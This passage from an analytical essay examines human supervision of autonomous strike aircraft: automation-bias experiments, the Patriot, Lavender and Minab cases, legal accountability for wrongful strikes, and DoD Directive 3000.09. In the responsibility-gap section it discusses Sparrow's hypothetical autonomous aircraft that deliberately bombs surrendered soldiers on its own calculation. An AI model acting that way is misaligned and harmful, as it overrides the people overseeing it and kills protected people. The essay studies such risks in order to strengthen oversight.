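| Wrong a quarter of the time | 7.1 | 0.48 | 6% | 2.9 |

A pilot who guesses stops half of all attacks, including half of the wrong ones. Each remaining attack is as likely to be wrong as before, and half the launchers survive. The better-practised pilot prevents most of the mistakes but leaves nearly three launchers able to fire on the transports. A human check is worth having only if the person can tell good targets from bad ones, an ability an air force can measure.

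### Whether people question the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military experiment on it, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

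People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of its recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence. If the same holds for aircrew, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more, and only fuller training would make them trust it less.

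However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was right. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested system. The experiment shows who is most easily swayed, but it is a poor guide to how often a trained pilot would give up a sound judgement.

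In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

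The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. It counts every trial in which someone kept their first answer after correct advice, apparently including trials where that answer already agreed with the AI. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice counted, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

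The cadets' results are encouraging, but the study can't establish that training caused them. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the public took the survey three years earlier. No participant was flying, under fire or responsible for a real death. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they overlook something when the machine gives no alert. At Halven, that second failure would occur if the software didn't label a launcher and the pilot never looked for it.

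Other civilians did worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and they reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random.

Rejecting a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Besides being sceptical of software, pilots therefore need to know when it is likely to be right.

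### Trust in AI dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme studied this problem in flight, aiming to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. In its best-known trials, AI software flew the X-62A in dogfights while a human pilot sat in the cockpit for safety. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds.

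Scielzo and Lin describe how the programme assessed trust by recording how pilots used the controls for the AI and where they looked. A pilot who trusts the AI should spend less time watching it and more on other work. But a pilot may also look away because the other work is urgent, so looking away does not necessarily indicate trust.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later study partly funded by the programme, tested a way of guiding pilots' attention. Pilots carried out combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software appeared to control the aircraft. With the attention aid switched on, they did the tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The increased trust is a benefit only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it, and outsiders can't judge that for the X-62A while its record is secret.

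Trust also seems to form early. In the F-16 simulator, participants rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 in missions with mostly or entirely accurate scores and 2.4 in the others. But when the first three scores in a mission were right and the last two wrong, trust did not fall significantly, even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. A pilot could therefore trust a jet for longer than they should if it starts well and then meets an unfamiliar decoy.

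Pilots may also be too slow to distrust a group of jets when one of them fails. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force study in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four simulated drones and chose one to make a strike. A faulty drone increased their workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. The lead researcher, Joseph Lyons, warned that the sample was small and that others needed to repeat the work. Dolan presents the result as good news, and it is if the fault is a broken sensor on one drone. But if all four run the same recognition software and one mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the pilot should immediately doubt the others.

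### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment meant to identify it as friendly failed. The operator had less than ten seconds, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which relies on an account by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot.

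The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until a person took a deliberate step. In April a crew was tracking what seemed to be a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready, killing the pilot of an American F/A-18. The officer either did not know the order would cause the system to fire or forgot under pressure.

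Automation bias explains only part of this. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system in automatic mode. In the second shootdown, the officer misunderstood what a command would do, rather than knowingly accepting a bad recommendation to fire. The new safeguard depended on the officer understanding that command.

A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming may die if it waits, but a strike pilot can usually let an unidentified lorry drive on, so the time pressure in these cases doesn't apply directly to strike aircraft. Strike pilots can, however, be confused about modes in the same way. If one version of a jet's software treats "prepare to attack" as a request for a firing solution, and the next treats it as approval to fire once the solution is ready, a pilot trained on the first could kill someone by accident.

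### Lavender

The second case comes from Gaza, and the evidence for it is disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

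The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later writers disagree about the 20-second figure. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) treats it as established. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong, and they emphasize the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Commanders could have set a low standard and reviewers could also have rushed. The testimony is serious evidence that some reviews were very short, but only records of review times could show how typical they were.

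Lavender reportedly recommended people on the basis of stored data, whereas a strike jet would identify vehicles from live pictures. The case is therefore little guide to how accurately a pilot could recognise a launcher. Twenty seconds might be plenty to recognise a farm lorry in a clear picture. If the testimony is right, though, moving the decision to a quiet room on the ground doesn't guarantee a careful one. The reviewers were safe from attack, but they had a great many targets, and their check could not detect the most important mistake, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't show whether he is a fighter.

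Target volumes are high in Ukraine as well as in Gaza. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people still validate the targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. At that rate, a single reviewer working day and night would have about 50 seconds for each one.

### What could make supervision work

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not cover defensive systems that can't tolerate a delay. ARI argues that people can't gain even a basic understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

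Aircrew seem to need longer than five seconds. In the French study, they took an average of 7.5 to 7.9 seconds on the first flight and still did no better than chance. After practice, they took 6.0 seconds and were wrong a quarter of the time. ARI argues that a Patriot operator with ten seconds could not effectively override the machine, which is hard to reconcile with its own five-second minimum. It describes five seconds as the lower end of what could work, and time as only one of several things an operator needs.

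A fixed five-second minimum is easy to write into software and to inspect, but a pilot could spend all of that time avoiding a missile. The law would also have to specify what the jet does when the time runs out, because attacking by default would treat a distracted pilot's silence as approval. Air forces could set a better minimum by testing how long trained crews take to catch mistakes in each kind of task.

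One way to run such tests is to plant mistakes. Airport screening software does this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then revealing the fake once the screener has responded. A jet could likewise report a false launcher to a pilot during training or on a quiet part of a flight. This would address a known weakness. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

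The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent as a warning that operators are rubber-stamping. A high rate alone is ambiguous, because a pilot should approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. Planted mistakes can be used to distinguish careful pilots from careless ones, but it takes many of them, because a pilot who catches ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter in the long run. Planting them in combat would be a bad idea because the pilot would lose time on fakes and might dismiss a real launcher as another test. The software must also ensure that approving a fake cannot release a weapon.

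Displaying the software's uncertainty could help pilots decide where to spend their time. In the F-16 simulator, each contact carried a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the readings from individual drones to see how the software had reached the combined score. They identified contacts much more accurately when the scores were right, but wrong scores misled them even though they could check the readings. Before an air force displays a score of 90 percent, testers should therefore confirm that about nine in ten such contacts are real. A short reason for doubt, such as "rear half hidden by trees", may be more useful to a pilot than a more precise score.

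Training has the best direct evidence, because the French experiment compared trained and untrained aircrew. But it tested them only one day after the training and on the same narrow task. Crews will probably need to practise again after each software update that changes how recognition or commands work. They should also practise refusing, in exercises where the commander wants an attack that would be wrong to carry out.

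### When approval costs lives

Military planners object that slow approval can get people killed. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each attack. The Cipher Brief points out that if dozens arrive at once, waiting for a human to approve every interception could let some through to kill soldiers and civilians. A strike mission can face the same problem. If a launcher is about to fire on a transport while the Halven pilot is evading a missile, the transport's passengers may die while the jet waits for approval.

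A veto is no safeguard if nobody has time to use it. When a person has half a second to stop an attack, requiring a button press adds delay without adding judgement. Planners who remove the button for this reason should also stop saying that a human approves each shot. The commander then relies on limits set beforehand and answers for every attack within them. That can be reasonable for Octopus, because its targets have nobody aboard and people rarely mistake an incoming attack drone for something harmless. It is harder to justify in a valley full of farm lorries, which have people aboard and can be mistaken for military vehicles.

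The pilot also has minutes rather than fractions of a second for most decisions about launchers in open ground. If the pilot still can't keep up, the commander can send fewer jets, search a smaller area, or limit how many requests reach the pilot at once. The commander could also have a second person on the ground check the pictures while the pilot flies. These measures may let some launchers escape or take people from other work, but they would give the pilot time to look at the lorry.

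## Answering for a wrongful strike

The Halven pilot could have time to look at a vehicle and still misidentify it. Suppose that at 0522 a jet sends a picture of a long vehicle under some trees, labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.93. The pilot studies the picture for eight seconds and approves the attack. The vehicle is a farm lorry with a tarpaulin over its load, and the missile kills the farmer and three children.

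The farmer's relatives may want an explanation, a trial, the end of somebody's career or money to live on. Different institutions handle these demands, and each requires different proof.

### Blame, guilt, discipline and state responsibility

People deserve moral blame when they do wrong without a good enough excuse, whether or not they are tried in court. Criminal guilt is narrower, because prosecutors must prove that the accused committed a defined offence with the state of mind it requires. Military discipline requires less proof. A superior can reprimand officers, remove them from a post or block their promotion for carelessness that falls well short of a crime.

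State responsibility concerns the country as a whole. A government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, as Kumar explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026). The victims don't have to show which soldier or official was at fault. In practice, the United States has usually made ex gratia payments, which are voluntary and made without admitting wrongdoing.

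An attack can therefore break the law without making anyone a criminal. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab, explains that the target of an attack must actually be military, even if the attacker sincerely believed it was. American doctrine, however, accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Whether the Halven pilot's belief was reasonable depends partly on people who never saw the picture.

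### Five people and one lorry

Two weeks before the mission, the supplier updated the recognition software. Its engineers noticed that the new version sometimes mistook covered lorries for launchers, and they described the fault deep in the release notes. Military testers ran the update on recorded flights that contained few covered lorries, and passed it. An official approved it for combat on condition that crews learned about the fault. The commander read a one-page summary that gave a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and left out the condition, and the pilot had trained on the old version.

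None of these people intended to kill a farmer, and each can blame someone else. The engineers disclosed the fault, but not where a busy officer would find it. The testers followed their plan, but could have asked whether farmers cover their lorries. The official set a sensible condition but never checked that anyone had met it. The commander could have asked what mistakes the software tended to make. The pilot saw a shape under trees and had no reason to look for a lorry's cab.

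Small changes to the case would shift most of the blame. If the engineers had hidden the fault, they would deserve more blame than any service member. If the pilot had received the warning and the cab had been plainly visible, the pilot would have the most to explain.

The company may be the hardest of the five to hold liable in court. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American military contractors can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The line in the release notes could protect the company by serving as that warning, even if it did little for the pilot.

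### What makes a wrongful strike a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The Halven pilot intended to hit a launcher, so a conviction for that crime is very unlikely. Just Security took the same view of Minab on the early evidence, arguing that even gross negligence would not meet the treaty's standard of intent and knowledge.

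Some courts have required only recklessness. A reckless person recognises a serious and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. In the 2003 trial judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar cites the case but acknowledges that experts disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Courts could therefore disagree about whether the same conduct is a war crime.

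At Halven, a commander who knew that the software confused covered lorries with launchers, and sent the jets without warning the pilot, might have been reckless, while one who never opened the release notes was negligent at most. Taken alone, this rule rewards officers for not reading warnings. Prosecutors can partly address this by examining how the commander checked targets. Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or even intent, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

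Negligence can still be an offence under American military law, because Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove intent to hit civilians, which makes this the more realistic charge over Minab, according to Just Security. But Article 92 generally doesn't cover civilian officials or a supplier's engineers, and the charge is for neglecting a duty rather than causing a death.

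### When the subordinate is a machine

A commander can also be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor joined in. Command responsibility requires that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known of it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, "should have known" is enough for a military commander. Just Security describes the mental test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that stricter test only to civilian superiors.

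An autonomous jet doesn't fit this rule, because it cannot form a criminal intention and so cannot commit the crime that the commander should have prevented. The commander also cannot punish it, although grounding the fleet would prevent a repetition. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a commander approves the mission well before the attack and can later deny knowing what the system would do, and that the system may act so fast that the commander has no warning before the harm occurs. It rejects the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" its output.

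That is probably right about command responsibility, but prosecutors could also charge the commander directly. A commander who sends jets into a crowded valley knowing that they cannot tell lorries from launchers may be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack, even with no subordinate involved. Negligence is harder to prosecute. If a human pilot deliberately murders civilians, the commander can be guilty of a war crime for negligently failing to notice the danger, but if a jet kills the same civilians, the commander's negligence leads at most to discipline or a dereliction charge.

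The pilot's approval at Halven doesn't close this gap. An honest mistake is not a war crime, so the commander again has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The same would be true of a crewed attack.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. The farmer's relatives could then receive compensation without working out which of five people failed. They might still want to know, and a government that pays from a central budget may have little reason to correct the people responsible.

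### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

These problems are easier to judge when compared with attacks in which people made every decision. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban held. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and a fault cut off their video and electronic messages. After they moved away to avoid a suspected missile, their targeting system pointed to an empty field. They then chose the hospital, a large building nearby that seemed to match the description they had received. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates were the hospital's.

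The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It removed some from their posts and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining, but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But the military said, as Kumar recounts, that "war crimes" usually meant intentional acts.

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 led to even less punishment. American forces had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found mistakes, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before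 launch, but the people directing the strike had missed it. In December 2021, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted advice from two senior commanders to discipline nobody.

Critics of autonomous weapons therefore can't assume that someone is properly held accountable when humans make the decisions. But in the older cases, investigators could ask the crew why they chose that building, while a jet's software may leave them with only a label and a score.

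### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Published death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 175. The building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016 or 2017. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates using outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Tomahawks fly to the targets people give them, so people selected this target, not an autonomous aircraft.

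The American findings are public only through leaks. An independent team sent its findings to Central Command in April, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress had draft bills that would force its release.

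In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, acting recklessly despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. According to Reuters' account of the report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, American forces relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaked American account focuses instead on a building that nobody had reclassified. Both could be true, but an investigator would want to know which one led to the attack. The mission's conclusions are not binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

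A trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it could try the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States can veto a referral.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of the AI's role. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said that the site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information, although it isn't clear why.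 No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans for the strike. These accounts can be reconciled, because people left a wrong entry in a database, software passed it on, and other people assumed the software would have caught it.

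The claim that an AI system chose the school on its own or misread a picture of it is conjecture. Just Security raised the possibility that Maven instead made an old error look like the result of careful analysis. The officials' remarks about over-reliance are consistent with that idea but don't prove it.

Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An officer who read such a warning and carried on may have been reckless, while one who saw no warning and trusted the software to raise one may only have been negligent. Reliance on the machine could therefore become a defence, so investigators have good reason to find out which officers saw the warnings.

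Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) calls the diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in itself. The Minab strike supports this, as Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system unconnected to the main targeting database. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in approving a target, and each can assume that somebody else has checked whether the building is still a barracks.

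### The argument that nobody would be responsible

In all these cases investigators could at least look for a person at fault. Some philosophers think that sufficiently autonomous weapons would make the search pointless. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn from their surroundings, so that neither their makers nor their users can fully predict them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a related argument to war. It runs roughly as follows:

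1. A military may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon acts for its own reasons, in ways that its designers and commanders neither choose nor control.
3. The designers and commanders therefore cannot fairly answer for what it decides to do.
4. The machine cannot answer either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Militaries therefore may not use such weapons.

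Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and nobody ordered the strike. Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) explains that if a future machine could suffer enough to make punishment meaningful, its life would probably matter morally, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would save nothing.

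The argument doesn't apply to the strike on the Halven lorry, because a pilot approved it. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for a time, but expects militaries to abandon such approval as battles speed up. The argument would start to apply if the commander let the jets select their own targets. Even then, Matthias's concern about unpredictable learning fits current software better than Sparrow's concern about a machine that acts for its own reasons.

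One reply is that the commander accepted the risk by launching the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander chose whether to activate it and could foresee that it might make errors. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers to illustrate the responsibility gap, but Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue that an adult who arms a child answers for the killings that follow, precisely because the child isn't competent to make those decisions. Their argument seems stronger, because a human who hands a lethal task to something incompetent commits a wrong by doing so.

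The reply is less convincing when the machine is competent. Every commander can foresee that a weapon might go wrong somehow, and if that were enough for blame, every accident with an ordinary bomb would be the commander's fault. Simpson and Müller address this by asking how reliable a system has to be. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses under an ordinary lorry, the engineer or the inspector may be to blame, but if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is. Simpson and Müller concede that weapons can create a similar "blameworthiness gap". Blame for a jet's wrongful strike therefore depends largely on who set the acceptable error rate, and whether that person had any right to impose the risk on farmers who never agreed to it.

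Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Victims' relatives would then know who was responsible, and a general whose career depended on the result might scrutinize testing more closely. But accepting blame doesn't make a person deserve it, and if the general had done everything reasonable, a prison sentence would be punishment for bad luck. The idea works better for resignation, public explanation and compensation than for criminal guilt.

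Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. An investigator can blame each of the five people behind the lorry strike for their part in it, without finding one who deserves all the blame. This removes much of the supposed gap in responsibility, but the reply fails where everyone met a reasonable standard and their small omissions became dangerous only in combination.

Such cases also arise without machines. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) belongs to a literature on group decisions for which no single member seems responsible. The outcome in Kabul was similar, since ten civilians died and officials punished nobody. Sparrow answers that accidents of this kind are regrettable exceptions, but that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible. Part of the dispute is therefore empirical. His argument would have force if autonomous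 jets left investigators with no one to hold responsible more often than crews do, but no air force has yet used such jets enough to find out.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that investigators blame somebody too readily. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". She argued that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they had rarely practised. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had made those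 errors likely.

The Halven pilot is in that position. The log will show the pilot's name, the time and the word "approved", while the decision to shorten the warning about covered lorries may be recorded only in somebody's email. A promise that a human approves every shot can make this worse, because it implies that the human was able to judge every shot. The Cove's article on strikes recommended by AI describes Australian commanders who must answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed", although published doctrine hasn't set out what standard applies to them.

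Elish's point doesn't excuse every operator. A pilot who had a clear picture, enough time and a proper warning, but approved the attack without looking, deserves the blame. Investigators should ask what the pilot could realistically have noticed and changed before they ask who approved the strike.

### How better information raises the standard of care

That inquiry gets harder if uncrewed jets do what their supporters hope. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, describes an "accountability paradox" in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and information available. A pilot dodging missiles may have a few seconds to identify a target, and the law allows for that. If a Fury flies ahead, draws the fire and sends back a clear picture, the pilot can stay on course and study it. A mistake that would have been excusable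 under fire may then be a failure of diligence.

People who can do more to protect others usually have a duty to do more, so this is less of a paradox than its name suggests. Still, lawyers could ask whether the pilot understood the software's confidence scores, questioned a doubtful label, or noticed that jamming had degraded the data. Khachatryan also warns that pilots may trust a wingman more after it has protected them, which is a form of automation bias. The commander should be held to a higher standard too, having had all night to learn what the software got wrong.

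The argument depends on the jets giving pilots more time to think, and not just more requests to answer. Khachatryan accepts that the benefit is conditional and wants its supporters to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilians present. Until they do, a court shouldn't assume the pilot could use information just because it was on a screen. Investigators could test this by replaying the mission in a simulator for other trained pilots, with the same screens and threats. If eight out of ten also approved the attack on the lorry, it would be hard to call the Halven pilot careless.

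### The records an investigation needs

The United States requires its forces to investigate credible reports of violations. After Minab, the Pentagon opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general outside the chain of command of those involved. An autonomous jet's records add evidence that no witness can supply, so engineers have to decide before take-off what the jet will record. Khachatryan calls for a tamper-evident package with the software version and settings, the sensor data sent to the pilot, the times of warnings and failures, any human overrides or hesitations, and the estimates of civilian harm displayed. The Cove adds a record of how people verified the target and whether anyone doubted the data used to train the model.

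For the Halven lorry, investigators would also need records from well before the flight.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Release notes, test results and conditions of approval | Who knew that the software confused covered lorries with launchers |
| The commander's settings and orders, with names and times | Who chose the score and who permitted the attack |
| Age and source of the map and intelligence | Whether somebody should have checked them again |
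| The jet's full sensor recording | What the vehicle looked like from every angle |
| A copy of the pilot's screen and the radio traffic | What the pilot could see and hear before approving |
| The state of the data link and the weapon's release time | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack |

The sensor recording and the copy of the pilot's screen must be separate. If the jet's camera recorded the lorry's cab but the software sent the pilot a picture taken ten seconds earlier, the fault lies in which picture the software sent. Even a perfect copy of the screen cannot show whether the pilot understood it, so investigators still have to interview the pilot.

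They also need a working copy of the exact software the jet was running. After several updates, the air force may no longer have a jet that behaves as that one did, and engineers can't tell from written notes how it would have labelled the lorry from another angle. With the old version and the sensor recording, they could rerun the attack and change one thing at a time, such as by removing the tarpaulin.

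If enemy fire brings down a jet, its recording may be lost. With each request for approval, the jet could send the pilot's aircraft a short record containing the picture, the label and the software version. The record would use little of the data link's capacity and would survive the loss of the jet. Jamming could still block the record, but under the Halven rules it would also block the approval.

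Good records help only if investigators can get them. The supplier may call its software a trade secret, and the military may classify the mission. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes three problems: having no one to blame, being unable to explain a decision, and public bodies failing to explain it to citizens. A complete log could solve the first two for an investigator with a security clearance but leave the farmer's relatives knowing nothing. An air force could reduce that risk by giving a sealed copy of the log to an inspector outside the chain of command and committing beforehand to publish a summary by a fixed date.

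## The United States rule: appropriate levels of human judgment

Before an American commander may send an uncrewed jet to a place like Halven, other officials have to test the jet and check that people can use it lawfully. Their main instructions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department's leaders issued this order to their own staff, so later leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

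### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the original directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The central rule in both versions is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This rule covers design, so engineers could satisfy it by giving the Halven pilot a clear picture of each vehicle and a reliable way to stop the jet, even if the pilot then approved every request without looking. A separate paragraph on conduct requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

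Most of the remaining text assigns responsibilities. The armed services must test each weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, certify that its operators have had the right training, and make sure commanders understand its limits. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such controls might have prevented a Patriot crew from firing by accident in April 2003. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, may use a weapon only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval.

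The 2023 revision added five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020. One is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. This changes nothing in practice, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets no numerical values for them.

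### Why it does not require a human in the loop

The directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which the Pentagon would not need if it had banned such weapons. American policy therefore does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does.

Officials repeatedly say that a human is always in the loop, but this describes current practice, which they could change without breaking the directive. The directive neither authorises nor forbids offensive, fully autonomous weapons; it names the officials who may approve them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* nevertheless takes the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapons, and notes that no report contradicts this. The department has not stated directly that none are in use.

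### A jet that attacks only what the pilot selects

If the Air Force bought jets for missions like Halven under the commander's revised permissions, the jets would be semi-autonomous weapons because the pilot confirms and approves each launcher. Their software may search the valley, track vehicles, suggest labels, rank the targets and time the shot, as long as the pilot selects what the jet attacks.

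Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, the directive's special approval process, unless they have a mode in which they are meant to select their own targets. Officials must document that the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding. The jet still has to meet the design rule and go through testing and a legal review.

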